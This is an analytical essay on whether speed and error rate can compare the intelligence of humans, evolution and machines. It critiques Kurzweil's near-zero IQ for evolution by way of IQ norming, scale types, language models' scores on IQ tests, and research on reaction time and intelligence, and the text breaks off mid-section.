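# Whether speed and error rate can compare the intelligence of humans, evolution and machines

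## Kurzweil's argument that evolution has an IQ just above zero

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, compares a person's results on a set of mental tasks with those of other people the same age. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), and again in a second book nine years later, Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer on the future of technology, concluded that biological evolution has an IQ barely above zero because it takes so long to produce anything. People work much faster, so by this measure they are more intelligent than the process that made them. If a creation can be more intelligent than its creator, then computers may one day be more intelligent than people.

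IQ tests reward both speed and accuracy. It is not obvious that speed and error rate can also compare a person's intelligence with that of evolution, which has no mind, or of a computer program. Kurzweil makes his argument in only about a page, and most of its difficulties lie in steps he takes quickly.

### The argument in its two versions

The 1990 book treats the matter under the heading "Evolution as an Intelligent Process". Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, returned to it in 1999 under the heading "The Intelligence Quotient of Evolution". Put together, the reasoning runs as follows:

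1. Most IQ tests have a time limit, because people think it better to solve a problem in seconds than in hours or years.
2. Time therefore belongs in the evaluation of any intelligent process, whether or not it is a person sitting a test.
3. Evolution has produced superb designs, the human brain among them, but it needed billions of years.
4. Set against that time, the achievement amounts to an IQ "only infinitesimally greater than zero".
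5. Human beings have achieved as much or more in thousands of years, so they are far more intelligent than the process that created them.
6. A creation can therefore surpass its creator, and machines may in turn surpass people.

Only Kurzweil's 1999 book defines the zero point of the scale, as "truly arbitrary behavior". With zero defined this way, "barely above zero" means that evolution does very slightly better than chance. The definition also helps him explain how so weak an intelligence could produce an eye. He argued that a small bias towards what works adds up to a great deal over billions of years, just as a tiny imbalance between matter and antimatter in the early universe left almost nothing but matter.

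The two books also give different dates for when machines will overtake people. In 1990 Kurzweil expected it "a sufficient number of decades or centuries into the future", but by 1999 he expected it within the lifetimes of most of his readers. The argument about IQ supports neither date, since it shows at most that machines can overtake people. He based the timing on his Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially.

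The sixth step may be safer than the steps that lead to it. Kurzweil mentioned that computers in 1999 already exceeded human intelligence in narrow fields such as chess, and a chess program that beats its own programmers has surpassed its creators at chess. If the IQ of evolution turns out to be a meaningless number, the argument no longer supports its ranking of humans, evolution and machines, or the claim to have measured it, but machines could still surpass people.

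### What an IQ test measures

Intelligence testing began in French schools. In 1904 the Minister of Public Instruction set up a commission on children who could not profit from ordinary lessons, and Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon wrote a set of tasks to help identify them, such as comparing weights or naming objects. Examiners used the results to give each child a "mental age", which they could compare with the child's real age. The American psychologist Lewis Terman then adopted the idea of dividing mental age by real age and multiplied the quotient by 100 (Ackerman, 2022, *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*). An eight-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 125.

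Most intelligence tests given one-on-one still mix memory and reasoning tasks with questions on vocabulary and general knowledge. According to Ackerman, their main purpose has been to predict how people will do in school and university. Kurzweil used the IQ score for a more ambitious purpose, to rate the intelligence of evolution.

Modern tests have dropped the quotient and kept the name. A publisher first gives the test to a norm group, a sample of people whose results fix what each score means. A person's IQ then depends on the distance between their result and the average of the norm group at their age:

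IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − M) / SD

Here x is the person's raw score, M is the average raw score in the age group, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's scores spread around the average. If the average is 40 points and the standard deviation is 8, someone with 52 points is 1.5 standard deviations above the average and has an IQ of 122.5. M and SD both come from other people's results. An IQ of zero would be almost seven standard deviations below the average, and it is doubtful whether such a score makes sense even for a human being.

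One number can represent how well a person does on many tasks because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern statistically as the general factor, or g.

Kurzweil's first premise concerns the time limit, which he knew was sometimes controversial but thought should not be. But psychologists have long distinguished speeded tests from power tests. A pure speeded test has easy items, too many for most people to finish, and the score is the number completed. A power test allows enough time for every item, so the score depends on how hard a problem the person can solve. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* points out that many real tests mix the two, since most people run out of time but the examiner still marks their answers for correctness. On such a test, one person can lose points by working fast and making mistakes, and another by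 working carefully and not finishing, and the total doesn't show which happened.

Time limits are common in testing, but not every psychologist includes speed in the definition of ability. L. L. Thurstone, one of the founders of mental measurement in the United States, deliberately left it out. He defined a person's ability at a kind of task as the level of difficulty at which that person has an even chance of succeeding "in infinite time". *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* cites this definition in its account of power tests. Applying it to evolution would mean ignoring the billions of years and judging only the eyes and brains that evolution produced, which would move evolution from the bottom of the scale to somewhere near the top.

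Kurzweil has a point, though, that ignoring time also leads to absurd results. A blind search with unlimited time and some way to recognise a right answer will eventually solve any problem with a finite number of possible answers. A thief who tries every combination will open the safe, but that doesn't show that he is intelligent. A measure of intelligence has to include time or effort in some way to distinguish good methods from mere persistence.

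Kurzweil gave three examples to show that speed matters to intelligence. Someone who suddenly notices a large, catlike animal crouching on a branch has a second or two to think of an escape. A manager who asks for a marketing plan does not want to wait a hundred years for it, and Kurzweil's publisher wanted his book before the end of the second millennium. These examples all involve deadlines, so they show that an answer can come too late to be useful. His argument needs the stronger claim that an answer in half the time is worth twice as much. His publisher would presumably not have considered him twice as intelligent if he had delivered the book in half the time. It is also hard to say what deadline evolution had.

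### Slow designs and fast ones

Natural selection, the part of evolution that produces designs, needs only inherited variation and a difference in how many offspring the variants leave. Organisms pass on their characteristics through DNA. Copying errors and other changes in the DNA, called mutations, make some offspring slightly different from their parents, and they arise regardless of whether they are useful. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, but occasionally one helps its carriers survive or reproduce. Those carriers leave more descendants than others, so the mutation becomes more common with each generation, and later mutations build on it.

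Kurzweil described evolution as a programmer and contrasted it with a human one. A human programmer makes a change for a purpose and tests it separately. Under natural selection, the only test of a change is whether the whole organism survives and reproduces, which also depends on the vast number of other features its genes control. He was surprised that such a crude technique works at all.

Kurzweil reached the low score by factoring evolution's achievements "by its ponderous pace". He gave no formula or figures, but the phrase most naturally means dividing achievement by time. If people have achieved as much in four thousand years of civilisation as evolution has in four billion years of life, as he claims they have achieved overall, then evolution works at a millionth of the human rate. Whether that is "infinitesimal" depends on the scale. On a scale that adds one point for every doubling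 of the rate, people would score about twenty points higher than evolution, and nobody would describe evolution's score as next to nothing.

Kurzweil's calculation also favors humans. An IQ describes one person, but the achievements of four thousand years came from billions of people who taught one another and wrote things down. Those four thousand years also leave out the time evolution took to produce the human brain and hands. One could argue that evolution's billions of years should be counted in the time human technology took, or that human achievements should be credited to evolution. Elsewhere in the same book, Kurzweil treats technology as the next stage of evolution, which makes it harder for him to separate the two.

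Because Kurzweil divides by time, speeding up evolution makes it more intelligent, and he accepted this consequence. In evolutionary algorithms, candidate solutions compete inside a computer, and the better ones go on to the next round with random changes. According to Kurzweil, these algorithms are effective because the computer speeds up time "a million- or billionfold". In a dialogue with an imagined reader at the end of the chapter, he said that evolution, if we speed it up, "can be smarter than us". He gave disease agents as a natural example, since a generation of viruses may take minutes or hours while a human generation takes decades, though he expected people to prevail over them in the end.

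By this measure, random change followed by selection has an IQ near zero in nature but an IQ above the human level on a fast enough computer. This is coherent if intelligence means results per year, but strange if it means how good a method is, because the method has not changed. Kurzweil seems to want both meanings. He called evolution a "sloppy" and "very inefficient" programmer, partly because of faults that more speed would not fix. Evolution cannot easily redesign anything from scratch, so mammals are stuck with slow nerve cells, and most human DNA seemed to him to be useless.

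### What a comparison would need

The comparison also includes computers. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, described the field in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2000) as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". Among machines, people now most often compare themselves with language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. They write an answer by making that prediction repeatedly. Kurzweil wrote both books before such systems existed in their present form. Language models make his question more pressing because, unlike evolution, they can take a written test.

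Ranking humans, evolution and machines by intelligence requires a scale that applies to all three. IQ is calculated from the average and standard deviation of a norm group of the same age, and evolution has no such group. Kurzweil's zero point works better because any system can do better or worse than chance. But he didn't define a unit, so nobody can calculate how far above evolution a person with an IQ of 100 is.

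Kurzweil measured time in calendar years. A biologist might prefer to count generations, or the number of organisms that lived and died along the way, since each was a kind of trial. For a computer, the natural measure is the number of operations, and an owner with more chips can often complete the same number in less time. Which process counts as faster can depend on the measure used. A population of viruses goes through a thousand generations in weeks or months, while a population of elephants needs many thousands of years for the same number.

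The only reason Kurzweil gives for evolution's low score is time. Errors enter his comparison indirectly, through the marking of tests and the role of random mutation. An error on a test is a wrong answer that the candidate hands in, and for a language model it may be a false statement. Evolution's errors can be counted in at least two ways, with opposite results. By Kurzweil's figure, the machinery that copies DNA makes about one mistake in a billion base pairs (the "letters" of the code), which would make evolution nearly error-free. But he also says that the vast majority of mutations make an organism worse, and if those count as errors, evolution is almost always wrong. Without copying mistakes, though, natural selection would soon have nothing new to work on. A harmful mutation may be less like a wrong answer than like a bad idea that a person tries out on scrap paper and crosses out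 before handing in the page.

Finally, comparing the three would require a shared task. People in the same age group who take an IQ test answer the same kinds of question under the same rules, so an examiner can learn something about them from differences in their times and errors. Nobody has given evolution and a person the same question. Kurzweil compared living things with human technology, which are quite different, and his judgement that people have achieved "as much or more" assumes some way of telling which achievement is greater. Without one, evolution may have taken billions of years and people thousands because it is much harder to get from single cells to a brain than from a brain to a computer.

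## What an IQ number means outside the people it was normed on

A modern IQ gives a person's position among people of the same age, and zero is just one very low position. When Kurzweil put evolution's IQ "only infinitesimally greater than zero", he instead treated IQ as an amount, like a weight, so that a score near zero would mean hardly any intelligence.

### Where an IQ of zero lies

Someone with an IQ of 115 did better than about 84% of their age group, and someone with 130 did better than about 98%. These percentages come from the normal curve, the bell-shaped distribution that IQ scores roughly follow. An IQ of zero is 100 / 15 = 6.67 standard deviations below the average. On a normal curve, about one person in 76 billion scores that low, and 76 billion is more than nine times the number of people alive. Norm groups are far too small to include such a person, so the figure is an extrapolation.

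The formula also allows scores below zero, such as an IQ of −5 for someone seven standard deviations below the average. On a test with an average of 40 points and a standard deviation of 8, someone who gets every question wrong is five standard deviations below the average and has an IQ of 25. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the same result would give an IQ of −20. So a person who shows no ability on a test can have an IQ well above or well below zero, depending on how much other people's results vary.

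Each age group has its own norms, so an 80-year-old and a 25-year-old with the same IQ may have solved quite different numbers of problems.

The older kind of IQ, mental age divided by real age, fits Kurzweil's argument better because it has a true zero and is a kind of achievement divided by time. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) traces this ratio to the psychologist William Stern in 1912.

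Suppose evolution has a mental age of 16 after four billion years. Its ratio IQ is 100 × 16 / 4,000,000,000, or 0.0000004, which fits the description "infinitesimally greater than zero". But with the same mental age, four thousand years of human civilisation would have an IQ of 0.4, and a 40-year-old an IQ of 40. Test performance stops rising at some point while age keeps rising, so the ratio falls for anything that lasts long enough. Ratio IQ measures the pace of a child's development and makes little sense for adults, let alone for evolution.

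### What dividing by time requires

Whether you can meaningfully divide one number by another depends on the kind of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, where the runner-up may have lost by a second or by a minute. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, but the zero is a convention. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as those for length, weight and time, has a zero that means none of the quantity, so one value can be twice another.

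IQ is an interval scale at best, so ratios between scores are not meaningful. If publishers had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, people with IQs of 130 and 65 would have scores of 700 and 267. The first person would have 2.6 times the second person's score instead of twice, even though both had given the same answers. The step from 100 to 115 may not even involve the same increase in ability as the step from 130 to 145.

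Researchers can build a test with a fixed zero if they give up the norm group. Liu and Shi (2015) did this for 50 search engines and 150 people in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*. Their "general IQ" is a sum of marks on 15 kinds of task, weighted using the judgement of 20 psychologists, and a search engine that gets everything wrong scores zero. Google scored 26.5, six-year-olds 55.5 and eighteen-year-olds 97.

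The eighteen-year-olds scored 3.7 times as high as Google, but that doesn't mean they were 3.7 times as intelligent. Five kinds of task, such as making up a story or finding the rule in a series, carried 60 of the 100 marks, and Google scored zero on all five. Without them, the ratio drops to 1.4. A scale with a zero point still doesn't give meaningful ratios if its designers choose how much each achievement counts.

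Kurzweil generally needs a ratio scale for achievement as well as for time. Ranking the two achievements is enough if people have achieved as much as evolution, because they took a millionth of the time and so worked faster. If evolution has achieved more, people have worked faster only if it has achieved less than a million times as much, and nobody can settle that without knowing what a unit of achievement is.

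Even a reliable rate close to zero would not give an IQ close to zero, because IQ compares a result with those of a reference group, and a rate close to zero may be average for that group.

### Why a test can stop measuring the same ability

In *Basic Questions*, the opening part of his introduction to artificial intelligence, John McCarthy (2007) denied that computer programs have IQs, on the grounds that IQ is based on how fast intelligence develops in children. That describes the old ratio of mental age to actual age, so this reason is weaker than it looks. His example of repeating digits is more convincing. A child who can repeat a long string of digits tends to do well at other mental tasks, perhaps because the string shows how much information the child can handle at once, but even a very limited computer can repeat digits. McCarthy expected a program's IQ score to be only weakly related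 to its usefulness.

Examiners use digit strings because, among people, performance on them indicates something else. McCarthy also mentioned a suggestion by Arthur Jensen, a leading intelligence researcher, that all normal people have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only in quantities such as speed or the size of short-term memory. If Jensen is right, this would explain why a few small tasks can reveal so much about a person, but a computer program need not have those mechanisms.

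What goes wrong with the digits is a failure of measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the ability in the same way in every group compared. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop using human tests to measure AI systems unless they have checked this condition. They start from a simple model of a person's score on one item:

X = α + λξ + ε

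Here ξ is the ability, which nobody can observe directly. λ is how strongly the item responds to it, α is a baseline that stays the same whatever the ability, and ε is noise. A test is invariant if, once we know someone's ability, it makes no difference to the expected pattern of scores which group they belong to. In symbols:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F is the distribution of scores and g is the group. For people tested on digit strings, λ is well above zero. For a computer that stores and prints text, λ is zero and α is full marks, so we can't infer anything about its other abilities from a perfect score.

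Items can fail in the same way when they appear in a language model's training text. The model may reproduce the answer to a hard puzzle without being able to solve a new puzzle of the same kind. People can also learn answers in advance, which is one reason publishers keep test questions secret, but language models are trained on far more text than a person could read.

Sühr and colleagues compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the arm had died. Kurzweil's near-zero IQ for evolution could be the same kind of reading.

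Researchers can check for invariance by fitting the model to people and to machines separately and comparing the values of α and λ. Some of this work concerns personality questionnaires. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Dorner and colleagues (2023) found that three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and that their answers did not group into the five traits found in people's answers. An intelligence test has right answers, so a habit of agreeing would distort its scores less. The finding is still a good reason not to assume that IQ tests work for language models, though it doesn't prove that they fail.

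### Machines that have taken the tests

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) tested ten language models on parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test that an examiner gives to one person at a time. They rewrote the items as written prompts, and clinical psychologists marked the answers. Since a model has no age, they had to choose an age group to compare it with, and chose people aged 25 to 29. They left out the processing-speed tasks, the part of the test closest to Kurzweil's argument, because they saw no clear way to give them as the manual requires. Without those tasks the test yields no overall IQ, so the models have scores only for its other parts.

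*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of the six models that could also handle images. Their IQ-scale scores were between 114 and 145 for verbal comprehension and between 139 and 150 for working memory, which includes repeating digits. For perceptual reasoning, which involves visual patterns and puzzles, five of them scored between 50 and 58, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81. GPT-4 Turbo scored 136 for verbal comprehension and 50 for perceptual reasoning. Only about 0.2% of people in the test's norm group show a gap that large. GPT-4 Turbo's three scores average 112, which describes none of them well.

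The digit task turned out much as McCarthy would have expected. All ten models in the 2024 study repeated nine digits, the longest string in the test, as do 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29. But one of them, Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on a device's own chip, managed only three digits backwards. Only about 1% of people have so large a gap between their forward and backward scores. Gemini Nano also failed every item that asked for letters and numbers in order. The task is easier for a model because the digits are still in its prompt while it answers. A person has to remember them after hearing them, and most people would do very well if they could read them off a card instead.

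The researchers wrote a harder test for their 2026 paper, using strings of up to 1,600 items. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, picked the correct reversed string 39% of the time, and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro did so every time. On visual pattern puzzles, accuracy rose from 29% to 80% between the same two models, so the very low perceptual scores describe the models of 2023 and 2024 better than current ones. But the new test has no human norms. Its reference point is an early Gemini model, so a score ranks a model only among other models.

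In a second study, Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 language models a self-scoring set of IQ tests from 1996, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*. The smallest models scored between 89 and 110, and the largest between 111 and 131. The best models reached about 125 on text questions but only about 103 on visual ones, and none could count the shapes hidden in an overlapping figure. The questions had been in print for decades, so some may have been in the training text, although that evidently did not help with the hidden shapes.

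Microsoft's Bing Chat offered three modes, "creative", "precise" and "balanced", which ran on the same underlying model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored up to 132 and the balanced mode did worst. A person's score may also vary with the instructions, but it is not obvious which of the three scores should count as the model's.

Much of the publicity about machine IQs comes from TrackingAI, a website that regularly gives models the online test of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) reports that the test has 35 visual puzzles. Models that can process images see the originals, and the others get a description in words. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask it the same question up to ten times.

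A model's IQ score can vary greatly depending on whether it gets the puzzles as images or words. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* lists April 2026 results in which GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 with images, which is in the top 1% of people, and 73 with words, which is in the bottom 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82 with images and 130 with words. It is hard to say which of the two scores is a model's IQ, and averaging them would not help.

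TrackingAI also keeps a set of questions unpublished so that models cannot be trained on them. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored 116 on this set, 20 points below its score on the public Mensa Norway test. The gap may mean that o3 had been trained on the public questions, or that the two sets are not equally hard. Prior exposure is a less plausible explanation for the newer scores, because they include high scores on the unpublished set. By July 2026 several versions of GPT-5.6 had reached 136 on it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

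Another website, AI IQ, publishes IQs without giving the models an IQ test. It converts their results on 12 benchmarks, such as sets of programming or mathematics problems, into IQs using curves that its creator calibrated by hand, according to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored near 136. That score depends on one person's view of how hard each benchmark is, while TrackingAI's 136 for GPT-5.6 is at least based on puzzles like those on human IQ tests.

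### What a human-normed score can still tell us

Some of these scores are still useful. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015), which gave a test for young children to a database of common-sense facts, describes the huge effort behind the norms as a great advantage of commercial IQ tests. With the norms, we can work out from a machine's score how many people would do better on the same items. A program that solves pattern puzzles at an IQ level of 130 does better on them than about 98 people in 100, however it solves them.

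This claim doesn't need measurement invariance because it concerns only the results, not the ability behind them. It does need comparable conditions, and they aren't comparable if a model gets ten chances to answer or works from a description of a picture that people had to look at. The claim also covers only the items tested. A person's high score on pattern puzzles is evidence about schoolwork and many other things, but somebody has to establish those connections separately for a program.

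This defence of machine scores does nothing for evolution, which has no test result to look up in the norms.

Kurzweil may have meant "IQ" loosely, as the British cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby did in a 1956 essay that appears in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. Ashby printed a graph of human IQs and pointed out that none were above 200. On the same page, he imagined a machine that would amplify intelligence as much as engines amplify muscle power, from a tenth of a horsepower to a thousand. He wrote that a worker using it could have "an I.Q of a million", apparently multiplying an average IQ of 100 by 10,000. A sensible reader would not take this figure literally, since it would be more than 66,000 standard deviations above the average.

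Read as charitably, Kurzweil's claim becomes something like "evolution does only slightly better than chance for the time it takes", which is reasonable and may even be true. But his argument began with real IQ tests and their time limits, and this looser reading loses much of their support. Examiners set a time limit to make results comparable, and they don't divide anyone's IQ by the time allowed.

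## What speed shows about human intelligence

The history of testing suggests that most IQ tests have a time limit for a practical reason, although Kurzweil thought it was because people consider a quick solution more intelligent than a slow one. Binet and Simon's test had no time limit, and the examiner asked harder and harder questions until the child could no longer answer them. Strict limits arrived in the 1910s with group tests such as the Army Alpha, which the US Army gave to recruits during the First World War. Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman (2022), in *Process differences as a function of test modifications*, point out that without a limit, the fastest people would have nothing to do while the slowest finished.

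A time limit could still measure part of intelligence, whatever the reason for setting it. Quick people may tend to be more intelligent, just as tall people tend to weigh more. Speed may also help to make them intelligent, or it may be part of what the word "intelligent" means. Kurzweil needs speed to be part of the meaning, because he counts the billions of years evolution took directly against its intelligence. Most researchers instead study whether quick people do better on intelligence tests and, if so, why.

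### Timed and untimed tests

The adult Wechsler test has both timed and untimed parts. People can take as long as they need to define words, answer general-knowledge questions or explain what two things have in common. Repeating digits and completing visual patterns also have no strict time limit. Examiners do time mental arithmetic and block design, which involves arranging coloured blocks to match a picture. Speed matters most in the processing-speed tasks. In the coding task, for example, the person has two minutes to copy as many symbols as possible, using a key that pairs each symbol with a number. Someone who works slowly but accurately will therefore lose points on only some parts of the test.

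Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices tests reasoning with visual patterns. Each question shows a pattern with a missing piece, and the person has to work out the rule to choose the right piece. The standard version allows 40 minutes for 36 questions, which psychologists generally consider enough for people to attempt every question they could get right. Researchers often allow less time for convenience. To see whether this changes what the test measures, Tatel and colleagues combined 142 studies of 26,848 people in total and compared the results by the time allowed per question.

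| Correlation of the matrices score with | 80 seconds or more, or no limit | 60–79 seconds | Under 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, easy tasks that involve memory | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Picturing shapes and how they fit together | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Other tests of reasoning | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Whole IQ tests | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. When people have plenty of time, their matrices scores share about 3% of their variation with scores on the quick tasks in the first row, which include coding. Under time pressure, they share about a quarter. If speed were a large part of what the untimed matrices measure, the correlation should have been high without time pressure. A tight time limit seems to make the test measure speed, which it otherwise measures very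 little.

The last row is more favourable to Kurzweil, since the rushed matrices have the highest correlation with whole IQ tests. This may be because many IQ tests also have time limits. The 0.69 comes from only three studies and the 0.17 from only two, and different people took the rushed and slow versions.

A time limit also determines what kind of question a test can include. Tatel and colleagues give the example of mental multiplication. Most adults know the answer to 7 × 8 by heart, so a test of such questions mainly shows how fast they can write. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper took people about six or seven minutes in an early study, so a ten-minute test could fit only one such question. Some people who are quick at the easy questions might be poor at the hard ones. In 1928, the psychologist Frank Freeman made a similar point about running. The best runners over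 100 metres are usually not the best over 10,000 metres, although the task in both races is to run as fast as possible.

### Reaction time and inspection time

Psychologists can also measure mental speed with tasks so easy that almost everybody gets them right. In a choice reaction task, for example, a person presses one button for a red square and another for a blue one. Early studies usually found a correlation of −0.30 to −0.40 between reaction time and intelligence, according to *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive* (Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues, 2025). The correlation is negative because shorter times go with higher scores. At that strength, someone whose reactions are one standard deviation faster than average would have an expected IQ between 104.5 and 106.

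It is well established that people with higher intelligence scores tend to process information faster. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, found this in a review of 172 studies with 53,542 participants. For some measures, the relationship was stronger when the speed task was more complex. This could be because more complex tasks also require some reasoning, and so don't measure speed alone.

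Reaction times include the time it takes to press a button, and some people may have quicker hands. The inspection-time task avoids this problem by letting people take as long as they like to answer. Two vertical lines appear briefly on a screen, and the person says which one was longer. The difference is easy to see if the lines stay visible for long enough, so the experimenter shortens the display to find the briefest one at which the person is still right, say, 85% of the time.

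In 1976 Ted Nettelbeck and Max Lally found a correlation of about −0.9 between inspection time and part of the Wechsler test. If this result had held up, a few minutes of comparing the lengths of lines could have replaced much of an IQ test. But the early studies used small samples with an unusually wide range of ability, which exaggerates a correlation. Tsukahara and colleagues put the average across later studies at about −0.3, or −0.5 after statistical correction. Even a correlation of −0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation in intelligence scores unexplained.

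### When better solvers take longer

These tasks are all easy. On harder ones, taking longer can be a sign of doing better. *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving* (Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues, 2014) found this among 1,020 people in Germany aged 16 to 65. The participants took computer-based tests for an international survey of adult skills, and the computer recorded their time on each task. Some tasks involved reading a text. Others involved solving a practical problem with a computer, such as finding web pages that met several conditions and using them to make a decision.

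People who took longer tended to do worse on reading tasks but better on problem-solving tasks. In the statistical model, the coefficient for time was −0.61 for reading and +0.56 for problem solving. The problems were also much harder. An average person had about a 33% chance of solving an average problem, compared with 65% for getting an average reading task right.

Goldhammer and colleagues explain the difference by how much of the work a person can do automatically. Practised readers recognise words and follow sentences without effort, so slow reading often means that something is going wrong. Solving an unfamiliar problem takes planning and checking, which people can't do automatically. The results within each kind of task fit this explanation. When a good reader had an easy text, taking longer went with a lower chance of a correct answer (a coefficient of −1.90), but when a poor reader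 had a difficult text, it went with a higher chance (+0.55). But the participants chose how long to spend, and someone who gives up after a few seconds will record a short time and a wrong answer, so the study doesn't prove that the people who failed would have succeeded by taking longer.

Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, found a similar pattern in data from 1,176 young adults who took a single 24-question matrices test with no time limit. People who got more questions right also took longer over their correct answers, with a correlation of 0.72. This could be partly because the test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so only the better solvers reach the hardest and slowest questions. To rule this out, the researchers compared people's times on each question separately. Higher scorers were faster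 on the first eight questions and slower on the other sixteen.

Guessing may account for some of this. A weak solver's correct answer to a very hard multiple-choice question is more likely to be a lucky guess, and people can guess quickly. People with higher general ability were still faster on two separate tests of simple mental speed, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.25. Speed on those tests had almost no relationship with how long people took over the matrices (correlations of 0.03 and −0.04), so a single figure for how fast someone thinks would be misleading.

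These results pose a problem for Kurzweil's method. If an examiner divided each person's matrices score by the time they took, many of the best solvers would lose much of their lead for working patiently on questions that others got wrong. A given person generally makes more mistakes when hurrying, and a good solver may know when not to hurry on a hard problem.

### Whether speed makes people intelligent

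Arthur Jensen thought that mental speed helps explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* describes the theory behind this view, which is that difficult tasks depend on many simple steps, such as taking in information and retrieving it from memory, so someone who performs these steps faster should do better on the whole task. Jensen also suggested that differences of a few milliseconds, repeated over months or years, could add up to large differences in vocabulary and knowledge. Kurzweil explained the eye similarly, as the result of a very small bias accumulating over a very long time.

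A correlation can't show whether Jensen was right, since something else may make people both fast and intelligent. A better test is to speed people up and see whether their scores improve. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, did this with nicotine. Participants took intelligence tests and did a memory task in which they remembered a short list and then said whether a particular item had been on it. Each person was tested both with nicotine and with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which they had received.

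Schubert and colleagues' conference abstract *Faster equals smarter?* describes an experiment with 47 participants. Nicotine made them respond faster and shortened the delay before a brain wave that follows a stimulus, but it had no significant effect on their intelligence scores (p = 0.078, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The researchers concluded that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence. This seems too strong, because such a small experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and the p-value was fairly close to the threshold. A dose of nicotine also can't test Jensen's idea that small advantages build up over years of learning.

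Schirner and colleagues note that people who practise speed tasks get faster at them without improving on other tests, which is some further evidence against speed having a causal role in intelligence.

If speed doesn't make people intelligent, the correlation between the two needs another explanation. Tsukahara and colleagues propose attention control, the ability to stay focused on a goal. A person whose mind wanders for a fraction of a second may miss the two lines on the screen, and may also lose track of a long chain of reasoning. They gave people many tests of attention, speed and reasoning, and found that differences in attention control statistically accounted for the relationship between inspection time and reasoning.

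Two smaller studies that they describe support the same conclusion. In one, with 31 people, the correlation between inspection time and IQ weakened from −0.39 to −0.17 once the researchers allowed for mistakes on the longest displays, which were probably due to lapses of attention. In the other, 25 people did the line task while repeating speech they heard. When they were told to concentrate mainly on the speech, the more intelligent participants did worse at judging the lines, perhaps because they were better at concentrating on the speech.

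This evidence is mostly correlational, and fast processing might itself make it easier to pay attention. Schubert and colleagues suggest that features of brain structure may also affect both speed and intelligence. Sheppard and Vernon report that the relationship between IQ and mental speed is largely due to genetic factors that influence both. That would fit either a shared cause or Jensen's theory, since genes could affect intelligence through speed. Speed may well contribute to intelligence, but nobody has shown that it is the main reason some people are more intelligent than others.

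### Whether speed is part of the meaning

Kurzweil's examples of the predator and the deadlines are meant to show that we wouldn't call a solver intelligent if its answers always came too late. This is a claim about how we use the word "intelligent", so no experiment can refute it. According to Tatel and colleagues, the psychologist Edward Thorndike and his colleagues stated the idea carefully in 1926, saying that when all else is equal, whoever reaches the right answer sooner is more intelligent. Most of us would probably agree that if two people solve exactly the same problems, and one needs a minute where the other needs an hour, the faster one is more intelligent.

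Thorndike's principle applies only to people who give the same answers. We can't use it to judge whether someone who solves ten easy problems in an hour is more intelligent than someone who solves one very hard problem in a day. To compare them, we would have to decide how much speed matters relative to difficulty. Thorndike and his colleagues noticed that tests mix the two in unknown amounts and recommended measuring them separately.

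Timed tests don't support Kurzweil's rule that halving the time counts as much as doubling the achievement. Apart from a few tasks with bonus points for quick work, a correct answer after five seconds earns the same credit as one after fifty, and an answer after the limit earns nothing. Under his rule, the five-second answer would earn ten times as many points.

Speed can reasonably be part of what we mean by intelligence, as long as we use it only to compare solvers who have done equally well. People and evolution have not solved the same problems, so speed doesn't help to rank them.

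### Comparing solvers that work differently

Even among people, a difference in speed shows a difference in ability only if they do the task in roughly the same way. Jensen suggested that all normal people share the same mechanisms and differ only in quantities such as speed and memory. If he is right, timing two people is a bit like timing two computers that run the same program, where the faster one must have the better hardware.

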